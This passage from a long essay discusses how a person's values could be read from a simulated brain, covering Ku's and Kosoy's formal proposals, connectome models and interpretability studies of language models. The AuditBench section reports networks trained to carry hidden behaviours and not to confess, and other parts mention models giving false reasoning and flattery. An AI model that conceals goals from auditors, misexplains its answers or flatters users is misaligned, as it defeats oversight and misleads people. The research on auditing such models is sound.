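The first copy ends up preferring the episode, and the second prefers sleep. Brandt's repeated exposure wouldn't help, because if the helper keeps alternating between the two accounts, $s$ eventually swings between one third and two thirds, and the verdict depends on which account the copy heard last.

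The order in which Ana learns the facts may not affect her choice, and a simulation is a very good way to find out. If every order leads to sleep, the helper can stop worrying about order. He couldn't try them all, because even 20 facts have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders, but he could learn a lot from a large random sample. If a substantial share of the runs ended each way, he would need a rule for combining them, and a majority vote among copies of Ana is no more obviously right than a vote among the parts of her brain.

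The helper also has to consider what he is doing to the copy. If running the program is enough to produce experience, a copy that reflects for a thousand years spends them alone, and resetting it erases whatever it has become. It would also have its own interests, such as company and continuing to run, which could affect its verdict about Ana. He could avoid telling it that it is a copy, but he would then be deceiving a person about the most important fact of their life, and he wouldn't get the fully informed verdict he is asking for. Estimating the verdict without running the copy avoids these problems only if a very accurate estimate doesn't itself amount to running it.

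### Ku's decision algorithm

June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, has tried to write a complete computer program for deriving a brain's values. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) introduces the project, MetaEthical.AI. The program assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it, though Ku thought that whole brain emulations would probably also suffice.

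In the first stage, the program looks for the *decision algorithm* that the brain implements, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of bare physical states. Suppose $b$ is a state of Ana's brain and $T(b)$ is the state that follows it. Let $f$ translate brain states into states of the decision algorithm, and let $D$ be one step of that algorithm. The translation has to satisfy

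$$f(T(b)) = D(f(b))$$

so it makes no difference whether we let the brain run and then translate, or translate first and then let the algorithm run. If $f$ says that Ana now wants sleep and believes she has to stand up to get it, and $D$ says that such a person stands up, her brain must go into a state that $f$ translates as standing up.

Many translations would pass that test, including some that label everything backwards. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists further requirements. The decision algorithm should compress the brain's causal workings well, have coherent probabilities, pursue its goals rationally, and explain as much of the brain as possible. A planner that ignores what Ana wants would explain too little of her brain, and a list of everything she does would not compress its workings enough. The rationality requirement counts against an interpretation on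 which she always wants the opposite of what she does. Lewis placed much the same constraints on interpreting Karl, and Ku also calls part of the procedure charity. The added assumption here consists of these requirements and the weights used to decide between them when they conflict.

A translation must also specify what the brain's states are about. Ku starts with sensory states, which refer to their own occurrence, and builds everything else from logical and causal combinations of them. On this account, Ana's concept of a bed would be something like "whatever causes certain experiences", which keeps what she means close to what is in her head.

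The second stage is meant to handle conflicts like Ana's. Ku defines a brain's *rational utility function* as the one its own decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value. What counts as better depends on the person's higher-order criteria, which are preferences about what to value and how to decide. For example, Ana might prefer not to be someone who plans her nights around cliff-hangers.

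Ku first tried to extract these criteria from the brain and apply them directly, then decided that brains are too messy. In the later version, the program simulates every possible continuation of the person and combines their utility functions with a social welfare function, which is a rule for turning many rankings into one. A continuation gets more weight the better it does by the person's own higher-order criteria, the more recognisably it is still the same agent, and the more likely it is to happen. The two copies that heard the accounts in different orders would both influence the result. A continuation that reflection had changed beyond recognition would get little weight, which partly answers Rosati's objection.

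A commenter asked how Ku could tell a distortion from a real value, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria. By this rule, it is a distortion if Ana stops wanting late nights because of a headache, but not if she stops because she has thought about what kind of life she wants. The rule is clear, but it gives higher-order preferences a lot of authority. Someone brought up to be ashamed of pleasure might wish she had no desire to watch television, and it isn't obvious that this wish is more truly hers than her enjoyment of the series.

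In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), a questioner asked about people whose social surroundings reward them for refusing to reconsider their moral views. The questioner suggested that people's basic norms fall far short of determining their actual views, and that status and environment determine much of the rest. A simulated continuation of a person also needs an environment, so whoever runs the simulations may influence the result by choosing one.

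Ku also accepted a technical correction, that the utility functions would have to rank gambles as well as outcomes. A combined ranking might put sleep first, a book second and the episode third, but a helper couldn't tell from it whether the book is better than an even chance of sleep or the episode. The program is far from practical. Ku said that Kolmogorov complexity was the only part known to be uncomputable and that an approximation could replace it, but the rest could take an astronomically long time. Ku considers the theory formal enough to construct an ethical goal for a machine, and says that extending it to philosophical questions in general would take more work.

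### Kosoy's score for utility functions

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has a method that doesn't look for beliefs or preferences among the parts of the program. It asks which goals the program is unusually good at achieving. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, measure how intelligent a program is relative to a goal by comparing it with policies drawn at random. If $\pi$ is Ana's policy, $\pi'$ is a random one, and $U(\pi)$ is how well a policy does by the utility function $U$, the measure is in essence

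$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log \Pr_{\pi'}\bigl[\,U(\pi') \geq U(\pi)\,\bigr]$$

and it is high when few random policies would do as well as hers. (Kosoy and Appel write it in terms of losses, which an agent tries to keep low.)

*PreDCA*, a summary of Kosoy's plan for a machine that identifies its user and then assists them, gives the formula for working backwards from a program to its goal:

$$\Pr[U] \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi'}\bigl[\,U(\pi') \geq U(\pi)\,\bigr]}$$

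Here $K(U)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function. A goal gets a high score if it is simple and the person is much better than chance at achieving it.

Suppose Ana's copy eats ten meals, eight of them when it is tired. As before, it has cake when tired and salad when rested. There are 1,024 ways to choose between cake and salad ten times, and for now each is equally likely to be the random policy. The complexities in the table are invented.

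| What Ana might want | $K(U)$ in bits | Share of policies that do at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| As much salad as possible | 5 | 1,013/1,024 | 0.03 |
| As much cake as possible | 5 | 56/1,024 | 0.57 |
| Cake when tired, salad when rested | 9 | 1/1,024 | 2.00 |

Two of the degenerate pairs score badly under this formula. If Ana wants nothing, every policy does as well as hers, so that goal gets credit only for being simple. If she wants the opposite of everything she does, every policy does at least as well as hers, and that goal gets less credit for simplicity because it is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that simplicity alone can't rule out such pairs. Kosoy's method goes further only because it also assumes that people are better than chance at getting what they want.

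The assumption causes trouble when someone usually fails to do what they want. Ana may want salad but be too tired to choose it at most meals. Salad still gets the lowest score in the table, and the goal that treats her habit as what she wants gets the highest. Each additional meal widens the gap because it doubles the score of the last row.

The remaining degenerate pair, in which Ana wants exactly what she does, is a version of that row. A commenter on *PreDCA* noticed that this pair would score highest if all policies were equally likely. Suppose a description of Ana's brain takes $B$ bits and she makes $n$ two-way choices. The goal of acting exactly as that brain would act then scores about $2^{n-B}$, which is very large when $n$ is well above $B$.

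The reply was to draw the random policies from a distribution that favours simple ones. Ana's own policy then has a probability of about $2^{-K(\pi)}$, and it always does at least as well as itself. The goal of copying it is about as complex as the policy is, so its score can't be much more than

$$\frac{2^{-K(\pi)}}{2^{-K(\pi)}} = 1$$

and it has no advantage over wanting nothing. This is a real improvement, but it also takes away most of what the method could say about cake and salad, because very short programs can order cake every time. The method works best for goals that are short to state but that no short program could achieve. If Ana gets to work across London despite strikes and closed stations, that is good evidence that she wants to get there. Choosing between a bed and a sofa takes no such skill.

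Another commenter argued that the formula favours crude versions of people's values. Suppose one utility function rewards certain chemical states in the brain, and another rewards the kind of happiness people would value if they were much wiser, which excludes the happiness of brains kept in vats and made to feel happy. An ordinary person's actions might score about equally well on both. If the second function takes 20 more bits to describe, the formula makes it about a million times less probable. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* raises a similar worry, that human biases may be too numerous and systematic for even a very capable theory to separate from shared values.

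*A short critique* also doubts whether the method can identify which programs the world is running. Roughly, Kosoy's test is whether the world would look different if a program had a different output. But if one program tries to show that some axioms are consistent and another tries to show that they aren't, their outputs depend on each other, so a world that runs only one of them would pass the test for both. An investigator with Ana's copy already knows which program he is running, so this problem matters less to him than to a machine that has to find its user from the laws of physics.

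He would be more concerned about a restriction on which preferences the theory allows. Kosoy and Appel's framework requires that, roughly, the more computations the universe runs, the better. Kosoy illustrates this with an agent who cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and a green room. Having both experiences must be at least as good as having one, and having one at least as good as neither. If the red room is a torture chamber, the theory cannot describe someone who would rather experience nothing. When a commenter pointed out that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, and asked how the framework could model them, Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know". About a year after the post appeared, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to it. According to later notes on the post, there do seem to be ways around the restriction, and a newer protocol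 called Physicalist Superimitation is an important candidate for aligning AI.

### Comparing the procedures

Armstrong once sorted the ways of establishing an imperfect agent's preferences into four kinds, though he thought some differed more in emphasis than in substance. The first is to *assume* that people have a true reward function and know what it is. The second is to use a *proxy* for their preferences, such as their answers to questions. The third is to look for the *best fit*, a reward function that matches the person whether or not they know it. The fourth is to *model their irrationality* by listing their biases and saying how to correct for each.

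The copy's answers are a proxy for the person's preferences. Armstrong liked proxies because they are real events and require no impossible assumptions about people. But he thought they give a machine a direct incentive to manipulate the result, as in the search through 300 wordings. A machine that assumes a true reward function at least starts out trying to discover it. The helper moves towards that approach if he treats the copy's answers as fallible evidence of something else, but then he has to say what that something is.

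Christiano's reflecting person is also a proxy, but is harder to tamper with. The person's verdict depends on a fixed starting point, and the machine that has to act on the verdict can't influence it as long as the simulated world takes no input from the machine. Kosoy's protocol gets similar protection by using the person as they were before the machine existed. The drawback of both is that Ana's later changes of mind don't alter the target unless the original verdict or goal allows for them.

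Kosoy's method looks for the best fit. Armstrong suggested a different way to do this, though he called his suggestion vague. He would estimate how complex human values are and consider only reward functions of about that complexity. This would prevent a crude theory of happiness from being chosen just because it is short, but someone would have to know how complex human values are. Ku's first stage also looks for a best fit. The second is closer to modelling irrationality, but it uses Ana's own standards instead of a psychologist's list of biases.

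Armstrong thought that some automated version of modelled irrationality might be best, and that a better model of people's errors would strengthen the other three approaches. This seems right for someone with a copy, who could use the model to learn which wordings mislead people and which conditions improve reflection. The model could also stop Kosoy's formula from treating every regular failure as a goal. Christiano could imagine cognitive science supplying such a model, but thought it much more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

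A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that when a preference is undefined or very uncertain, a machine could try to preserve the person's ability to choose, even if the person will predictably choose less well. Ana's helper might then turn off autoplay and leave the remote beside her. This would give her a moment to decide, but it would also make her a little more likely to go to bed.

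## What complete access to simple brains and artificial networks has shown

Nobody can try these procedures on Ana, because nobody has simulated a human brain. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to the connections between cells is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. People have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 cells in that piece, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The closest cases are worms and flies, whose wiring researchers have mapped completely, and artificial neural networks, which anyone with the files can copy exactly, run on any input and inspect at every step.

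Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an "emulation" if it produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, and a "simulation" if it only gets the outputs right. The copy of Ana's brain would be an emulation, while a chatbot trained on her diary would at best be a simulation. The chatbot might write just like her, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up.

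### Worms and flies

The worm *C. elegans* has 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has yet built a model that reproduces everything the worm does. One of the best models, from 2024, covers 136 of the neurons and makes a simulated worm zigzag towards a chemical that attracts it.

The wiring diagram leaves out much of what makes the worm move. In 2023, researchers activated the neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't spread as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that affect neurons they aren't wired to. The worm's genes code for more than 300 signalling chemicals called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no simulation that includes them.

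Philip Shiu and colleagues had more success with the fruit fly. In 2024 they built a model of the adult brain from its wiring diagram, with over 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Each model neuron simply adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, which sets how strongly every connection in the brain acts. The model agreed with 91 per cent of 164 experimental results. That is impressive for one adjustable number, though most of the tests concerned feeding and grooming, whose circuits biologists already knew well, and the team had set the number using the feeding circuit. (Shiu is also an author of the survey.)

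To decide that a circuit is "for" feeding, the researchers started with the cells at its two ends: taste cells that respond to sugar, and a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They activated the taste cells in the model and saw which neurons in between responded. Then they silenced some of those neurons in the model to see whether the motor neuron stopped firing, and compared the results with real flies in which they had silenced the same cells. They also used light to switch cells on in real flies and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis.

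The fly's wiring shows how the sugar cells drive the motor neuron, but the word "feeding" comes from biologists who have watched flies eat. Similarly, young zebrafish respond to sudden sounds and vibrations by bending into a C and darting off. People call this an escape because of what triggers it and what it usually achieves, and the fish's wiring alone shows neither.

A circuit's function is also different from what the animal wants. A heart is for pumping blood but doesn't want to pump it, and a fly could have a feeding circuit without wanting anything. A realist such as Schroeder would look for a dopamine signal that changes connections when the fly gets a reward. The fly model can't contain one, because its dopamine cells only excite their neighbours. Hunger probably depends on chemical signals too, and it affects what flies choose, with hungry flies often picking cooler places than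 well-fed ones. So the fly model leaves out much of what someone looking for preferences would want to examine.

These gaps show that even a complete wiring diagram of Ana's brain would contain much less than the copy the argument supposes. They aren't evidence against a perfect simulation, which would include all of the brain's chemistry.

### Reading a network's attitudes

An artificial neural network consists of numbers in a computer, and researchers can read all of them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats interpreting such a network as a new version of Lewis's problem about Karl. Lewis's interpreter starts with the physical facts about a person, whereas Chalmers's starts with the computational facts about a network, including its structure, its activity, its history and what it would do in other conditions. The interpreter has to use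 these facts, and some about the network's surroundings, to work out its *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot. Chalmers points out that nobody has the facts needed to do this for Karl, but people nearly have them for networks.

Knowing which concepts are active in a network is not enough to identify its beliefs and goals. A network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. A network that represents a war might believe the war has happened or have the war as a goal. Chalmers therefore proposes a long-term project he calls *thought logging*, which would list a network's attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

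The best results so far concern something like belief. In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained a *probe*, a simple program that learns to read one fact from a network's activity, to tell whether a given square held a black tile. The probe succeeded, so the activity carried this information. To test whether the network used it, the researchers changed the activity so that the probe would read the tile as white. The network then made moves that suited a white tile.

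The researchers could label the activity in this experiment because they always knew where the tiles were on the board. A probe for goals would need examples of activity labelled "wants to win" and "doesn't want to win", and the board doesn't show which label is correct. Chalmers says that probing doesn't obviously extend to goals without independent information about them.

Another method starts only from the structure of a network's activity. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite that activity as a short list of features. Researchers trained one on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million possible features, of which about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude's answers kept returning to the bridge.

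Researchers didn't have to specify which features the autoencoder should find, but the features then needed names. Claude itself did much of the naming, by describing the text that activated each feature. A feature's name doesn't establish what kind of state it is. Claude has a "sycophancy" feature that is active when it flatters people. As Chalmers notes, someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone having it as a goal. The feature might be a sign of a habit rather than a concept or goal.

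A third method is to read the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. It is already in English and often includes goals and probabilities, so nobody has to label it. But experiments have found that it often contains false explanations for the model's answer, much like the ones people gave when they defended photographs they hadn't chosen.

Chalmers thinks a theory of what gives mental states their content could eventually supply the missing labels, though he admits that nobody has a complete one. He finds it plausible that desiring something partly means taking actions one believes will bring it about. As with Ana, this rules out the reversed reading but doesn't settle what the network wants when its tendencies conflict.

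### Fitting a utility function to a network's choices

Researchers can also ask a network to choose between outcomes before examining its activity. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models and a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

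They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In their formula, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, which measures how much its utility varies from one choice to the next. The chance that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

with the same S-shaped curve $\Phi$ that researchers fitted to the monkeys' choices of juice. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a goldfish has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

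Larger models fitted the formula better. The largest had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Probes of the models' internal activity predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

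Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems of their own. But they trained the probes on utilities fitted to the models' answers, so all the labels rest on the assumption that a model prefers whatever it picks, which is also the assumption behind reading C of Ana's meals. A model might instead pick the answer it expects a helpful assistant to give. This matters for the finding that GPT-4o's choices implied a willingness to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the same model, if asked outright, may deny valuing one country's people above another's. They trust the pattern of choices over the denial, although both are answers to questions.

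Later studies disagree about how consistent such choices are. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models on four subjects, including animals and government policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. However, such preferences can fail to become incentives, as the paper's title indicates.

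In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found much less order in seven models whose files are public. They tested a rule that any chooser with one fixed ranking must follow if the same amount of random noise affects every option. If such a chooser picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same.

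Mazeika and colleagues' formula lets the noise differ between outcomes, so a chooser that followed it could break this rule, but its usual choices could not form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in the model GPT-OSS 20B. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, the model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

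Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model combines several consistent rankings, which it may have learned from the writing of millions of people. A ranking by majority vote among parts of a brain would produce cycles in the same way. The best fit to GPT-OSS 20B's moral choices used the equivalent of nearly four rankings, while the best fit for Gemma 4 31B used only one. Chawla and colleagues use the rankings to account for the behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism.

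As a control, they also asked the models which of two American cities has more people. Only one ranking of cities by population is correct, yet the answers of one model, OLMo 3 7B, were best explained by nearly five. Those rankings presumably reflect confusion about cities, not several sets of values. So finding several rankings in a network's moral choices doesn't show that it has several sets of moral preferences.

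A model's answers can also depend on how researchers present a choice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between short-term and long-term options. Changing the scenario around the choice moved some models' answers by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

A language model could be used to interpret Ana instead, and it might need few extra labels because it was trained on a great deal of writing about people. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar use by asking six models to judge numerically how much a described person would value different flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. Such a model might still get individual comparisons right, but an interpreter who relied on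 its numbers could mistake the model's inconsistencies for Ana's.

### Looking for a goal that someone has planted

None of these studies provides an independent way to check conclusions about a network's preferences. One way is to train a network to have a particular tendency and see whether someone who doesn't know about the training can find it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 networks for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and concentrated on versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the behaviours resemble goals, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and others are more like bad habits, such as inventing citations. The researchers planted some behaviours by training on sample conversations and others by training on documents that described the behaviour, then trained the networks not to confess.

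The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each network 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if a separate language model, which had the correct answer, judged that at least one guess matched the planted behaviour.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5 per cent |
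| Chat, plus many openings for replies that the network had to continue | 51.6 per cent |
| Chat, plus many messages that the network wrote as if it were the user | 53.2 per cent |
| Chat, plus many pieces of plain text that the network had to continue | 58.0 per cent |
| Chat, plus a tool that altered the network's activity to make it more honest | 22.3 per cent |

The three best tools only change the network's input and collect its output. Tools that examine or alter its activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent for networks that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but made almost no difference for networks that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of network.

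This is surprising if one expects the inside of a network to reveal more than its behaviour. But the result may reflect the limits of the tools and the auditor more than what the networks contain. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools turned up good evidence that the auditor failed to use, sometimes because it couldn't tell the evidence from noise. The success rates also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 87 per cent of audits of the easiest networks.

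*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer result from examining networks' internal activity. Researchers gave two networks three odd objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They compared each network's activity on prompts that brought out the objective with its activity on ordinary prompts, and found features that responded to phrases such as "Consider Lunaria Mousse". But they already had prompts that made the network talk about the mousse, so they knew what to look for. The feature might also represent only the dessert, while the goal of promoting it is represented elsewhere in the network.

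In both studies, the researchers could tell whether an auditor was right because they had trained the behaviour into the network themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates similar tools, notes that it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally. A network, if it wants anything, also doesn't always end up wanting what it was trained to pursue, just as people may not want the children that evolution shaped them to have.

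### What an interpretivist should say about a chatbot

An interpretivist needs only the best account of what the chatbot does, but philosophers disagree about whether that account should include beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models have internal representations and whether they are disposed to act in the right ways. They argue that the models meet key conditions for representation under several leading theories. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) start from the opposite view, that a language model only passes on what people have written, as a printing press does. They defend the idea that even new text from a model can inherit its meaning from human writing, but they think cases in which a model seems to refer to something new pose a separate problem for this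 view.

Dennett's test somewhat supports the claim that chatbots want things. With the short description "It wants to answer the user's question", we can predict much of what a chatbot will type. An interpretivist like Dennett may count that as a modest sort of wanting, whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

It is harder to say what has the preferences. To get the political preferences of more than 30 politicians and party averages, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play each of them. The network gave different answers in each role, so attributing them all to the network would give it contradictory preferences. An interpreter could instead choose between two accounts that predict the same text. One is that each character has its own preferences and the network has none. The other is that the network has one constant aim, which is to say whatever suits its role.

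We can tell a human actor's preferences from those of his role by watching what he does when he goes home. Sheshadri and colleagues tried something similar with a network. Their most successful tool took it out of its role as an assistant by having it continue plain text. But the text may only bring out another role. An interpreter might do best to attribute preferences to a character in a particular setting, and to attribute to the network only the preferences that all its characters share.

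### What carries over to a human brain

Some of this would help an investigator with the copy of Ana's brain. He could train probes for her beliefs about her surroundings because he controls what the copy sees, much as the Othello researchers knew the state of the board. He could trace circuits between the senses and the muscles, as the fly researchers did. Unlike a chatbot, a human brain has reward signals that biologists have studied in other people and in animals. Ana also has one body and one continuous life, so there is less doubt than with a chatbot about whose preferences he is looking for.

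Having every number in an artificial network hasn't made its goals easy to find, and a human brain is far more complicated. This evidence is about real investigators using present tools, so it can't show that an ideal reasoner would fail. Success in finding a planted goal also wouldn't show that an ideal reasoner could do without labels.

The investigator could give the copy a known preference by making it thirsty, if he were willing to treat it that way, and then check whether his method found that preference. But a thirsty person seeks water, enjoys it, learns from getting it, and says afterwards that she wanted it. A method could pass the test by tracking any one of these, so he would still not know which to trust when Ana reaches for the remote control at eleven o'clock.
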